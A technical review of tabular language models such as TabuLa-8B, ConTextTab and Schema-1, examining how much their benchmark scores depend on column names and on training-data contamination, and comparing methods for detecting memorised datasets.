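TabuLa-8B receives everything as text, including the target's name and a list of permitted answers. ConTextTab embeds cells that contain words in the same way as column names, and processes numbers separately. *Relational Transformer* (Ranjan, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2025) works with databases of several linked tables, so it combines each column name with the name of its table. *TabSTAR* (Arazi, Shapira and Reichart, 2025) receives each number twice, once as a range in words next to the column name and once as a standardised number. Schema-1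 has four separate inputs, and the one for names becomes zero when a table has no names.

### TabuLa-8B with placeholder names

*Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* tests whether TabuLa-8B relies heavily on column names, as its developers suspected it might. The paper uses UniPredict, a benchmark of 169 tables with mostly informative column names. The test replaces these names with X1, X2 and so on, replaces the target's name with Y, and leaves the values unchanged.

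On the tables where 16 labelled rows fitted into the prompt, the correct column names consistently added 3 to 5 percentage points of accuracy. With 32 labelled rows, accuracy was nearly the same with and without them. The developers suggest that the model relies more on the values when it has more labelled rows, which fits the results for TabLLM and for prompted models.

However, the 32-row result may also come from a different set of tables. TabuLa-8B can read 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and a table is included in that result only if 32 of its rows fit. This favours tables with few columns and short cells, where column names might matter less regardless of the number of rows.

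This control met all three criteria in the audit by Sheem and colleagues, but it still leaves some meaning in the prompt. In one of TabuLa-8B's example tables, the task is to predict the weather from the date, precipitation and maximum temperature. Placeholders remove the word "precipitation", but the prompt still lists rain, sun and snow as the permitted answers.

TabuLa-8B still beat the original TabPFN and XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees, without the column names. Its lead was smaller on benchmarks from OpenML, a public repository where names such as "Var1" are common. That comparison is less informative than the renaming test because the benchmarks' tables differ in more than their column names.

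### ConTextTab and the words in the cells

Spinaci and colleagues tested ConTextTab on CARTE, a benchmark whose tables contain a lot of text and few numbers. They renamed the columns col1, col2 and so on. Average R² fell from 0.724 to 0.703, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point from 76.9%. The loss was small but consistent. The version with the correct names did better in 92% of the comparisons.

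The words in the cells mattered more than the column names. When Spinaci and colleagues kept the names but replaced each distinct text value with an arbitrary number, R² fell by 0.048 and accuracy by 2.7 points.

In another test, Gemma 3, a language model, received five random rows from each table and wrote a description of every column, which was added to the column's name to make it more informative. The longer names won only 57% of the comparisons, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4). The original names may already have been clear enough, or the small text-embedding model may not preserve the details of a longer description.

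It is a little surprising that names still helped ConTextTab, which can use up to 8,192 labelled rows at a time, when TabuLa-8B stopped benefiting from them at 32 rows. One possible explanation is that text columns can contain so many different values that even thousands of rows don't show how each one relates to the target. Another is that ConTextTab keeps the same weights for every table, so it can't adjust how it combines names with values when the names become meaningless.

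The effect may also depend on the task. *Beyond Row-Level Prediction* (2026) tests how well models represent tables. Replacing column names with positional ones changed two of ConTextTab's average scores on its synthetic data by −0.07 and 0.00.

### Random strings for columns the model has never seen

Chen, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Tabular Incremental Inference*, studied a situation in which column names ought to be especially useful. Their model, TabII, learns from a table with some columns missing and receives those columns only when it makes predictions. For example, a hospital might start measuring a newly discovered marker of Alzheimer's disease after training its model. No labelled row includes the new column, so its name is one of the few clues to what it means.

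TabII processes each row in three ways: with an ordinary neural network for tables, with a fine-tuned TabPFN, and with a language model that reads a description of the task and the columns. Chen and colleagues replaced the column names with random strings on two datasets:

| Dataset | Correct names | Random strings | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.749 | 0.735 | 0.713 |
| Income | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.855 |

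The reported accuracy losses of 1.9% and 2.1% are relative figures, equivalent to drops of 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points.

The Diabetes result is weak evidence. The table has 768 patients, and at most a fifth were available for testing, so a difference of 1.4 points is about two patients. Income has 32,561 rows, so chance is a less likely explanation for its result.

Chen and colleagues also removed whole components of TabII. Removing the language model lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.5 points on three datasets, and removing TabPFN lowered it by 1.1 to 2.5. TabII evidently still works with either one removed, which may be why random names affect it so little.

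### The Schema-1 comparison

The losses are much larger in a comparison by Erol and colleagues, who developed Schema-1 and ran the test themselves. They used 20 classification datasets from OpenML with only numerical columns, and removed the column names entirely. The mean AUROC was as follows (TabuLa-8B's score with names is its score without them plus the loss they report):

| Model | With names | Without names | Loss |
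|---|---|---|---|
| Schema-1 | 0.9435 | 0.9318 | 0.0117 |
| TabuLa-8B | 0.9367 | 0.8658 | 0.0709 |
| ConTextTab | 0.9289 | 0.8541 | 0.0748 |
| TabPFN | 0.9336 | 0.9336 | 0 |
| XGBoost | 0.9212 | 0.9212 | 0 |

Removing column names lowered Schema-1's score far less than it lowered the scores of the other two name-reading models. Without names, Schema-1 scored slightly below TabPFN, which never receives them. Erol and colleagues nevertheless write that Schema-1 ranks first on every benchmark, and their summary of this test lists TabuLa-8B as the best competitor. They also write that Schema-1 without names outperforms both other name-reading models with names, but their figures support this only for ConTextTab, not for TabuLa-8B.

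They define a "data language model" partly by its robustness to missing names. The loss must not exceed a small threshold fixed in advance:

```
AUROC with names − AUROC without names ≤ ε
```

They set ε for Schema-1 to 0.0117, exactly the loss they measured, so Schema-1 could not have failed this part of the definition.

The comparison also favours Schema-1 because Erol and colleagues fine-tuned it on each task's labelled rows, which gave it a chance to adapt to missing names. TabuLa-8B and ConTextTab are designed to work without fine-tuning.

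Some of Schema-1's other scores are so high that an outside group should check them. On a well-known diabetes dataset, seven competing methods had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.84, and Schema-1 had 0.96. On a blood donor dataset, the competitors scored between 0.71 and 0.75, and Schema-1 scored 0.94.

One possible explanation is that copies of the test tables remained in the model's training data. Erol and colleagues excluded the benchmark datasets by their identifiers, which would miss a copy stored under a different identifier. If the model was trained on a copy of a test table, it might identify the table from its values, and removing the column names would then reduce its performance only slightly.

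### Why TabuLa-8B looks robust in one test and dependent in the other

TabuLa-8B lost practically nothing at 32 labelled rows in its developers' test, but 0.07 AUROC in the Schema-1 comparison. Erol and colleagues cite the papers on TabuLa-8B and ConTextTab as evidence that such models get substantially worse without meaningful names, although both papers found modest losses. The two tests of TabuLa-8B differ in at least four ways:

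| | TabuLa-8B's developers | Schema-1's developers |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Replaced with X1, X2 and so on | Deleted |
| Datasets | 169, with text and numbers | 20, with numbers only |
| Measure | Accuracy | AUROC |
| Labelled rows for TabuLa-8B | Up to 32 | Not stated |

Deleting the names probably explains much of the difference. TabuLa-8B learned from millions of tables in which every value followed a name. Deleting the names removes that format, which a placeholder name preserves, as in "The X1 is 58".

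ConTextTab has a similar problem, because it relies on column names to tell columns apart. It rescales every numerical column to the same mean and spread. If a patient's age and cholesterol are both slightly above average, removing the column names may leave the two cells with almost the same starting vector. The network can still compare each cell with others in its column, but that is a less direct clue. If the names are replaced with "col1" and "col2" instead, the vectors remain different.

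**The choice of datasets** may also contribute. Informative column names should matter more on purely numerical tables, because the cells contain no words to interpret. But many OpenML names are uninformative, and deleting a name like "Var1" removes no information about the subject. If the 20 datasets include many such names, the large losses must come mostly from the change in format.

The measures also capture different things. TabuLa-8B's developers counted an answer as correct only if the generated text exactly matched the right class. AUROC depends on how the model ranks all the rows, which can get worse even when no predicted class changes. Suppose a model gives four patients these probabilities of heart disease:

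| Patient | Has heart disease | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | Yes | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| C | No | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | No | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the model predicts disease for scores above 0.5, it classifies three of the four patients correctly in both cases. But the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75, because patient B now ranks below patient C. Measuring only accuracy would not reveal this loss.

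The number of labelled rows could matter for TabuLa-8B, which might have received fewer than 32 in the Schema-1 comparison. It is less likely to explain the result for ConTextTab, which can use thousands of rows and still lost slightly more. Since two such different models lost nearly the same amount, the cause seems more likely to be a feature of the test that affected both.

TabPFN reached 0.9336 from the values alone, so the values contained enough information to match or beat ConTextTab's score with names. ConTextTab's drop to 0.8541 therefore shows mainly that the model works badly without names, and is little evidence of how much useful information the names contained. The same reasoning applies to most of TabuLa-8B's drop.

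Erol and colleagues also tested random strings in place of names, which can separate these explanations. If TabuLa-8B scored about as well with random strings as with the real names, the broken format would explain the loss from deleting names; if it scored as badly as with no names, the missing meaning would. But they give figures only for the losses from deleted names.

### Ways to make a model depend less on names

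Schema-1's developers emphasise keeping names and values in separate inputs. They report that, without any names, Schema-1 identified the right industry out of 10,000 for 457 of 500 datasets. If that result holds up, the values can supply much of the context that names usually provide. Here too, the training data may have included copies of the test datasets.

Separate inputs can't be enough to keep the loss small, because ConTextTab also encodes names and values separately before adding them together, and it had the largest loss in the comparison. Erol and colleagues do not compare Schema-1 with a version that lacks the separate inputs, so Schema-1's small loss could equally come from fine-tuning or its training data.

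TabSTAR's separate treatment of numbers has clearer support, although the evidence concerns accuracy more than robustness to missing names. Arazi and colleagues varied what the text said about each numerical column and scored the versions on a scale where 0 is the worst model and 1 the best on each dataset:

| Text for a numerical column | Classification | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.386 | 0.386 |
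| Name and range | 0.544 | 0.584 |
| Name, range and quantile | 0.593 | 0.596 |

Adding the range made a large difference, so the name was far more useful when the text also indicated the size of the number. But every version in the experiment kept the names, so it can't show how TabSTAR would perform without them.

**Training on tables with missing column names** should help a model handle such tables later. TabSTAR's training data includes some purely numerical tables that lack column names. *Segment-driven Structural Induction and Semantic Alignment for Heterogeneous Tabular Representation* (2026) describes a method that hides some column names during training and makes the model recover them from the values. It also hides some values in the same way. The method is meant to teach the model how names and values relate, but it also gives the model practice with incomplete names.

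A developer could go further and replace the names with random strings in some of the training tables. The model would then have to learn to use names when they are informative and ignore them when they are not. The TransTab experiment offers some indirect support for this approach, since consistent but meaningless identifiers worked about as well as real names. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether some training tables had random names, then test both with correct names, placeholders and no names.

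**Fine-tuning on the task itself** has the best evidence. Ranjan and colleagues shuffled the column and table names given to their Relational Transformer, which they had trained on other databases. They measured the effect before and after fine-tuning on the new task:

| | Correct names | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC before fine-tuning | 0.701 | 0.695 |
| AUROC after fine-tuning | 0.772 | 0.775 |
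| R² before fine-tuning | 0.228 | 0.205 |
| R² after fine-tuning | 0.332 | 0.332 |

The small loss disappeared once the model had trained on the task. TabLLM showed much the same pattern.

The Relational Transformer didn't depend much on names in the first place, though. Its input includes past outcomes for the same customer or product, and removing those lowered its AUROC before fine-tuning from 0.701 to 0.538. Shuffling names tests the model's sensitivity to their content, so it doesn't show how the model would do with placeholders. Fine-tuning also requires enough labelled rows, which rules it out where names help most.

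A developer can also use a main predictor that doesn't see column names and add a language model beside it. In *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings*, Schindler, Schambach and Höhne (2026) trained versions of Gemma 3 on tables for this purpose. The language model reads the column names once, in a header line, followed by up to 128 labelled rows. It then converts each row of the table into a long vector, which they compress to 32 numbers and attach to the row as extra columns. A conventional model then makes predictions from the extended rows.

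With TabICLv2, a model similar to TabPFN that doesn't use column names, the extra columns raised average R² on CARTE from 0.553 to 0.775. On TabArena, a benchmark of mostly numeric data, they lowered it from 0.799 to 0.785. Much of the gain on CARTE probably comes from the text in the cells, which TabICLv2 can't interpret by itself, so these figures don't measure how much the names contribute.

The extra columns are optional, which is a practical advantage over models like ConTextTab that don't offer that choice. If a table has poor names and little text, its owner can leave the extra columns out and use the name-blind model as it is, with no loss from missing names.

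## Tests for whether a model already knows the dataset

A model that saw the Adult census table (called Income in the TabLLM paper) in training could recognize it from the column name "fnlwgt", and might then recall its rows or their typical values. The name labels a column of survey weights and appears in hardly any other table, whereas a name like "age" appears in thousands and gives a model little information about where a row came from. The weights have almost no relation to income, so the name adds no useful domain knowledge.

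In *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data*, Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen (2025) gave 15 language models the column names of nine tables and asked which dataset each list came from. They also gave the models only a dataset's title and asked for its column names. The GPT and Gemini models answered correctly for most of the well-known tables. None of the 15 models did so for a thyroid cancer table released after all their training cutoffs, so the questions were probably hard to answer by luck.

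T0, the model behind TabLLM, showed almost no sign of recognising the datasets, with a combined contamination score of 0.01 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4. This makes it less likely that column names helped TabLLM by letting it recognise the datasets. But Ronval and colleagues tested only four of TabLLM's nine datasets and left out Car, where the names helped most. T0 may also have scored low just because it is bad at answering open questions.

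A model may be able to reproduce a table's column names but not its rows. In an early version of their work on memorisation, Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on FICO, a credit-risk table that people can download only after registering. In a normal chat, GPT-4 replied that it did not know the column names, but it listed them correctly when the prompt included similar answers for other datasets. It could not reproduce the rows.

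### Reproducing rows word for word

To test for memorised rows, Bordt and colleagues used the fact that most public tables are also text files:

| Test | What the model receives | What it has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The first few rows of the file | The rows that follow |
| Row completion | Consecutive rows from a random place in the file | The next row |
| Feature completion | One row without a nearly unique value, such as a passenger's name | The missing value |
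| First token | Consecutive rows from a random place in the file | The first few characters of the next row |

Nobody can work out a passenger's full name from their age and fare, so a model that keeps getting such values right must have seen them. These were GPT-4's results on two of the tests:

| Dataset | Rows completed | Missing values completed |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 (passenger's name) |
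| Iris | 125 of 136 | – |
| Wine | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 (malic acid) |
| Diabetes | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 (family-history score) |
| Adult | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 (fnlwgt) |
| California | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 (median income) |
| ACS Income | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 (occupation) |

A model can get a few answers right without having seen the dataset if rows repeat or values are easy to guess. For example, many people in ACS Income, a table of 2022 survey data that resembles Adult, have the same occupations.

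GPT-4 could continue the opening rows of the Adult and California datasets but not rows from elsewhere in the files. Bordt and colleagues suggest this is because programming tutorials often print the first few rows of a table, so those rows appear on many web pages.

A model that fails these tests may still have learned something from the table. When Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to generate rows for the California Housing dataset, only 0.1% were copies of real rows, but the correlations between columns closely matched those in the real table. They therefore distinguish memorising a dataset from learning its statistical patterns, which could help a model predict the target even if it can't reproduce any rows.

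### The same table in four formats

Memorised rows matter for a benchmark only if the model uses them when it makes predictions. To find out, Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 each table in four formats, with 20 labelled rows. Each format builds on the one before:

| Format | What changes | Accuracy on Titanic | Accuracy on ACS Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Perturbed | Digits change slightly, and new values replace names and ID numbers | 0.82 | 0.78 |
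| Task | Column names and categories get new wording with the same meaning, and the prompt no longer gives the dataset's title | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Statistical | Column names become X1, X2 and so on, categories become numbers, and all numbers are on a standard scale | 0.65 | 0.57 |

On Titanic, the first change lowered GPT-4's accuracy of 0.96 by 14 percentage points, to about the level of logistic regression (0.79) and gradient-boosted trees (0.80). GPT-4 could still identify the table, because the column names stayed the same and the prompt still gave the dataset's title, but it no longer had the passenger's name or the exact numbers that would identify the row. The original score therefore depended heavily on recalling individual passengers.

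Changing digits by about 1% should hardly affect predictions based on domain knowledge, because a slightly different fare barely changes a passenger's estimated chance of survival. The perturbed format is therefore a good way to separate recall of specific rows from knowledge of the subject. It can't detect whether a model is using general patterns it learned from the dataset, since these would still apply to the altered rows.

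A model can memorise a table without using it to make predictions. GPT-3.5 completed 194 of 250 Titanic rows and 238 of 250 passengers' names, but its accuracy at predicting survival was only 0.81 with the original data and 0.78 with the perturbed data. A positive memorisation test is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't measure how much the score is inflated.

GPT-4's accuracy on ACS Income hardly changed until the last format, when it fell from 0.77 to 0.57. Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern on three other tables that showed no sign of memorisation. They conclude that the models rely on column names and on the natural scale of the values. But the last format also turns categories into numbers, so "female" might become 1. As with the disguised Iris data, the drop therefore can't be attributed to the column names alone.

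Accuracy did not drop significantly on Spaceship Titanic in the statistical format, an exception that supports the domain-knowledge explanation. The table is artificial and describes a fictional accident, with column names that refer to fictional things, so the models may have had no relevant knowledge to use.

GPT-4 may have seen some of the tables classed as "unseen", though. The version that made these predictions had training data up to December 2023, after Spaceship Titanic came out, and it knew that table's column names. For some of the "unseen" tables, the main evidence that the model had not seen them is that the memorisation tests found nothing.

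### Multiple-choice questions about the rows

Silvestri, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge of Public Tabular Datasets in Large Language Models*, tried to detect contamination in models that can't reproduce rows word for word. They first posted the work in October 2025 and have since revised it substantially. The revised version uses four variants of each table. Here they are for an invented table of heart patients, with ages from 29 to 77 and cholesterol from 126 to 564:

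```
real         age = 58, sex = male, chest_pain = typical, cholesterol = 219
resampled    age = 44, sex = male, chest_pain = none, cholesterol = 303
swapped      age = 48, sex = female, chest_pain = none, cholesterol = 471
obfuscated   f1 = 58, f2 = c1, f3 = c0, f4 = 219
```

The resampled variant draws each value at random from its own column, so the values in a row no longer belong together. The swapped variant consistently exchanges the categories within each column and reverses the numbers, so an age of 58 becomes 77 − 58 + 29 = 48. The obfuscated variant replaces the column names and categories with codes but leaves the numbers unchanged. The prompt includes the dataset's title in all variants except the obfuscated one.

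Each variant has 200 completion questions and 200 existence questions. A completion question hides about a fifth of a row's columns, never including the target, and offers five possible sets of values. An existence question shows five complete rows and asks which one is in the dataset. Random guessing would get 20% right on either type.

Silvestri and colleagues compare each model with random guessing using McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that one of them got right and the other got wrong. If the model were just guessing, these questions should split about evenly. On Titanic, Llama-70B answered 57% of the completion questions correctly, or 114 out of 200. A random guesser would get about 40 right, and about 23 of those would be questions that Llama also got right. That leaves 91 that only Llama got right and 17 that only the guesser did:

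```
test statistic = (91 − 17)² / (91 + 17) = 50.7
```

They count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing on the real variant. At the 1% level they use, a value above 6.6 is significant. By this rule, all six models they tested were contaminated with Titanic and Adult, five with Credit (a table of credit card defaults) and four with Iris. They found no contamination on Blood, Diabetes, Mushroom or Gamma (a table of telescope measurements).

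These are Llama-70B's scores on the completion questions:

| Dataset | Real | Resampled | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Adult | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Credit | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Iris | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Diabetes | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Artificial control | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

### Can domain knowledge beat random guessing?

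The decision rule works only if a model that has never seen the dataset would do no better than chance, which isn't true for at least some of the questions. One question from the Adult dataset describes a married man who went to professional school, works 67 hours a week and earns over 50,000 dollars. The options for his age and occupation include an 82-year-old clerk, an 84-year-old farm or fishery worker and a 39-year-old professional, and most people would choose the professional without having heard of Adult.

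In the resampled variant, each row is a random combination of values, so the visible values give no clue to the hidden ones and there is normally no real row to remember. If the wrong options were as typical of their columns as the right one, no strategy could average more than 0.20. Llama-70B scored 0.54 on Titanic and 0.57 on Adult, so the right option must usually have been the more typical one. A model can choose a typical age or fare with only a rough idea of what such values look like.

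On Titanic, Llama-70B's advantage over guessing was 0.37 with real rows and 0.34 with resampled rows, so about 92% of it remained when there were no real rows to recall. Results on the existence questions were similar, with 0.42 for real rows and 0.41 for resampled ones. Silvestri and colleagues attribute the resampled score to knowledge of how values are distributed in this particular dataset. They may be right, but general knowledge about people and ship fares could also produce it.

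One baseline favours the options with the most common values in each column. None of the six models did significantly better than this baseline on the real rows of Adult, so the evidence that all six were contaminated with Adult is weak. The table is so widely copied, though, that it was very probably in their training data.

Hiding the column names and categories lowered Llama-70B's score on Titanic from 0.57 to 0.28, which Silvestri and colleagues read as a sign of knowledge tied to the original dataset. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (February 2026) cites their earlier finding that accuracy fell to near chance without meaningful names and categories, and takes it as a sign of memorised datasets. But a model that relied only on domain knowledge would lose just as much, because it couldn't know that "f5" is a fare or that "c1" means female. This variant also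 removes the dataset's title, so it can't isolate the effect of the column names either.

The results for Credit and Diabetes are harder to explain, because Llama-70B did much better when the names and categories were hidden, reaching 0.68 on Credit and 0.42 on Diabetes. In the first version of the paper, the researchers suggested that models were using statistical regularities in the numbers of the Credit table. That seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why the model would do worse with the real names. These scores do show that a model can beat random guessing without any names to recognise.

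As a negative control, Silvestri and colleagues generated an artificial table that no model could have seen. All six models scored close to chance on it, so the question format doesn't reveal the answers. But the table has no meaningful column names or categories, so domain knowledge couldn't help. A better control would be a new table about a familiar subject, such as a recent income survey. If models beat random guessing on that too, a score above chance wouldn't show that a model had already seen the dataset.

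Mushroom, Blood and Diabetes partly fill this gap, because their columns have real meanings and the models still scored near chance. Ordinary knowledge evidently isn't enough to answer these questions for every table. It probably helps more with questions about a person's job and age than with questions about the details of a mushroom.

Iris is the most convincing of the four positive results. Llama-70B's score fell from 0.53 to 0.25 when the rows were resampled, so typical values explain little of it. It fell to 0.17 in the obfuscated variant, which left all the measurements unchanged, so the model needed the names or the title to use what it had learned. Even so, the model may not have recalled any rows. One question hides the sepal length of a setosa and offers 6.1, 5.1, 5.0, 6.8 and 7.0. Setosa sepals are about 5 cm long, which rules out all but two options, and guessing between those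 would give a score of about 0.50. Much of the online information about setosa sepal size probably comes from the Iris dataset, so domain knowledge and dataset knowledge are almost the same here.

Whether a model appears to know a dataset can also depend on how many columns the test hides. When Silvestri and colleagues hid half the columns instead of a fifth, Qwen-32B's score fell from 0.81 to 0.28 on Credit but rose from 0.47 to 0.69 on Iris.

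### Withholding a class

In August 2026, Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for memorised targets with the probe that produced the Iris result reported earlier. They removed every labelled row of one class from the prompt, then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to classify rows of that class. The eight conventional models they tested all scored zero, because such models can only choose among classes they have seen. Claude gave the original label almost every time for Iris and a breast cancer table, and often for Wine and a table of banknotes.

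The prompt gave neither meaningful column names nor the dataset's title, so if Claude was recalling these tables, it recognised them from the values.

However, a model could also get the right answer without remembering the dataset. The classes were integers, and the prompt stated that labels start from 0 and mentioned both class 0 and class 1. If all the labelled rows of the breast cancer table belong to class 0 and the new rows look clearly different, a model could conclude that the new rows must belong to class 1.

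The same hints were present for the other tables, where Claude was less successful at recovering the missing class, so the hints alone are not enough. But the four tables that Claude got right all have well-separated classes, which makes an unfamiliar class easy to notice. Logistic regression reaches an accuracy of 0.97 on Iris and 0.98 on Wine. Memorisation is still a likely explanation for such famous datasets, and GPT-4 could reproduce many rows of both Iris and Wine. Researchers could test whether class separation explains the result by running the probe on a new artificial table with equally well-separated classes, which Claude could not have memorised.

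### Where the methods disagree

The three methods have mostly been used on different models, so disagreements between them aren't necessarily errors. They still show what each method tends to detect:

| Dataset | Rows completed by GPT-4 | Multiple choice, Llama-70B | Withheld class, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 125 of 136 | Contaminated | Named almost perfectly |
| Wine | 84 of 164 | Not tested | Often named |
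| Titanic | 222 of 250 | Contaminated | Not tested |
| Adult | 0 of 250 | Contaminated | Not tested |
| Diabetes | 79 of 250 | Not detected | Not tested |

The multiple-choice questions probably failed to detect prior exposure to the Diabetes dataset. Bordt and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters could continue the first rows of this table, so a model of that size and family had evidently been trained on at least part of it. The questions tend to use rows with unusual combinations of values from anywhere in the table, so they would easily miss a model that has memorised only the first rows. Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show that a model has never seen a dataset.

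Word-for-word tests detect memorisation of only the opening rows of Adult. The multiple-choice rule flags the dataset for every model, but ordinary knowledge about jobs and incomes could explain that result. Exposure to Adult seems to have had little effect on GPT-4's predictions. Its accuracy across the four formats was 0.81, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.63, close to the pattern for ACS Income, which GPT-4 showed no sign of having memorised.

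Reproducing nearly unique values is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence that a model has seen a table, because domain knowledge can't supply those values. The withheld-class probe tests the target itself, which is what a benchmark scores, but it works only when the target is a class. The multiple-choice questions may detect weaker traces of a dataset, but positive results can't count as contamination until they are compared with results on new tables about similar subjects.

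Developers who have a model's training data can also search it for the test tables. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* found that only one paper on tabular language models, the one on TabuLa-8B, explicitly addressed contamination.

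## Searches of training data and re-scored benchmarks

TabuLa-8B's developers published T4, the collection of tables they trained it on, so other researchers can search T4 for test tables instead of inferring from the model's answers whether it saw them in training. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Aditya Gorla and Ratish Puduppully searched T4 for the datasets on which TabuLa-8B scored highest. They also re-scored the model on 165 of the 169 UniPredict datasets, which come from the data-sharing site Kaggle.

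### Accuracy against the most common class

TabuLa-8B is 94.9% accurate on a table of stroke patients, but so is a rule that always gives the most common answer. Gorla and Puduppully therefore report lift, which is the model's accuracy minus the majority-class baseline. Each prompt contained four labelled rows. These are the results in percentage points:

| Target | Datasets | Median lift | Mean lift | Datasets with no gain |
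|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 64 | +2.5 | +2.7 | 30 |
| Several classes | 55 | −0.3 | +10.9 | 30 |
| Quartiles | 46 | +32.6 | +35.6 | 5 |

In a quartile task, the model predicts which of four equally large groups a numerical target, such as a share price, falls into. Guessing is right only about 25% of the time, which leaves far more room for lift than a table where 95% of the rows belong to one class. Some quartile tasks also include a column that nearly reveals the answer. For example, a Bitcoin table with the closing price as its target includes the adjusted closing price, which is usually the same number. Of the 20 datasets with the highest accuracy, 11 are about stock prices or similar series.

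TabuLa-8B may still have learned something from the 65 of 165 datasets on which it had no lift. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are ill, and a model correctly identifies 6 of them but also flags 8 healthy people. Its accuracy is 88%, below the 90% it would get by calling everyone healthy, but it is much better than chance at finding the ill patients, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43. Gorla and Puduppully found a negative kappa on only 12 datasets, so TabuLa-8B did no worse than chance by this measure on at least 53 of the 65 datasets without lift.

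The baseline also uses the class frequencies of the whole test set, which can't be determined from four labelled rows. More rows can change the result considerably. On a two-class Spotify table with a 51% baseline, Gardner and colleagues, who developed TabuLa-8B, measured 64% accuracy with four labelled rows and 98% with 32. The re-scoring shows that the model's average accuracy is a poor guide to what it learned, but not how well the model would do with more rows.

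### What was in the training data

The clearest overlap is a table about married women's participation in the labour force. All 753 test rows are in T4, including their targets. This is part of one row in each version:

```
test       row 728, kids618 = 3, age = 41, nwifeinc = 77.0, lfp = ?
training   row 728, k618 = 3,    age = 41, inc = 77.0,      lfp = no
```

The model's 99.6% accuracy on this table is therefore not good evidence that it can handle new data. It doesn't prove recall either, because the model could have predicted the answer from the columns for hours worked and wages. A woman with no working hours and no wage is probably not in the labour force. XGBoost, which had no earlier exposure to the table, reached 98.6% after training on 32 rows.

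In other cases, the same records appear in several training tables. Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for two days from the Bitcoin table. They found one day in three parts of T4 and the other in four parts, each time with the closing price that the model has to predict. They found similar matches for Netflix, Yahoo and Tesla share prices.

In a third kind of overlap, the training data can contain answers to a task without containing its test rows. One task gives the date of a Peloton workout and asks for the day of the week. T4 appears to contain no Peloton records, but 844 records in unrelated tables contain both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday", most of them from power-grid monitoring. Gorla and Puduppully call this task leakage, since the model could have memorised the weekday instead of calculating it.

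This probably should not count as contamination. Which weekday a date falls on is domain knowledge that applies to any table with dates, and the names "Workout_Date" and "Workout_Day" indicate where to use it. Still, a high score on this task is not evidence that the model can find patterns in a table.

### Why renamed copies are hard to find

Ordinary deduplication compares hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing "kids618" to "k618" changes the file's hash, so deduplication treats the two versions as different tables. Gardner and colleagues used hashes to remove exact duplicates from T4, then flagged any benchmark table whose column names all appeared in a single training table. This check would miss the copy above, which lacks the names "kids618" and "nwifeinc".

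Comparing the values avoids the problem with names but has gaps of its own. Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues (2026), in *FlexTab*, searched the 300,000 tables used to train their own model, which also reads column names. They turned each cell into a number *h* with a hash function and added up the numbers in each row:

```
row fingerprint = h(3) + h(41) + h(77.0) + h(no)     (modulo 2^64)
```

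The sum doesn't depend on the names or order of the columns, but it changes if a column is missing or if 3 is written as 3.0. This method would also miss the labour-force table, because the test version codes the target as 1 or 0 and the training version codes it as "yes" or "no".

The row fingerprints matched 8 of the 158 evaluation tables. Polewczyk and colleagues then used a neural network to find similar tables, had Claude Opus 4.6 examine the closest matches, and checked the accepted matches by hand. This raised the total to 25, so the fingerprints had missed about two thirds of the overlaps found. For two of the 25, the matching tables lacked the target column.

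Other developers have used looser comparisons. *TabDPT-Turbo* (2026) describes a check that puts rows and columns in a standard order and allows small numerical differences, but it only compares tables of the same size. *STRABLE* (2026) looks for rare values that two tables share, which works even if someone has renamed the columns. By its rules, 2% of T4 plausibly overlaps with the STRABLE benchmark. None of these methods would flag the Peloton task, because there is no copied table to find.

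### Did the overlap raise TabuLa-8B's scores?

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that up to a third of their benchmark tables may be in T4. Their name check flagged 102 of the 329 tables, including 50 of the 169 from UniPredict. They found no clear evidence that this possible overlap affected the results. TabuLa-8B's lead over XGBoost was larger on the tables that were not flagged, and accuracy had no clear relationship with the number of matches.

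They regard a third as a cautious upper limit, because tables with common column names can match by accident. But the check misses renamed copies, so the true share could be higher. The comparison of flagged and unflagged tables is also hard to interpret. Tables with generic names are more likely to be flagged, and TabuLa-8B does better when names are informative. Better column names could therefore explain its larger lead on the unflagged tables, and might hide a benefit from contamination.

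But a table's presence in T4 doesn't prove that TabuLa-8B trained on it. The model was trained on about 8 billion of the collection's 100 billion tokens. If tables were drawn at random, a table with one copy in T4 had roughly an 8% chance of being included, and a table with four copies had a 28% chance of being included at least once (1 − 0.92⁴). Training also used one randomly chosen target per table and adjusted the model only on its predictions of that target. A Bitcoin table, for example, might have been used to predict trading volume, with the closing price among the inputs. However, Llama 3, the model that TabuLa-8B started from, may already have been trained on any of these tables.

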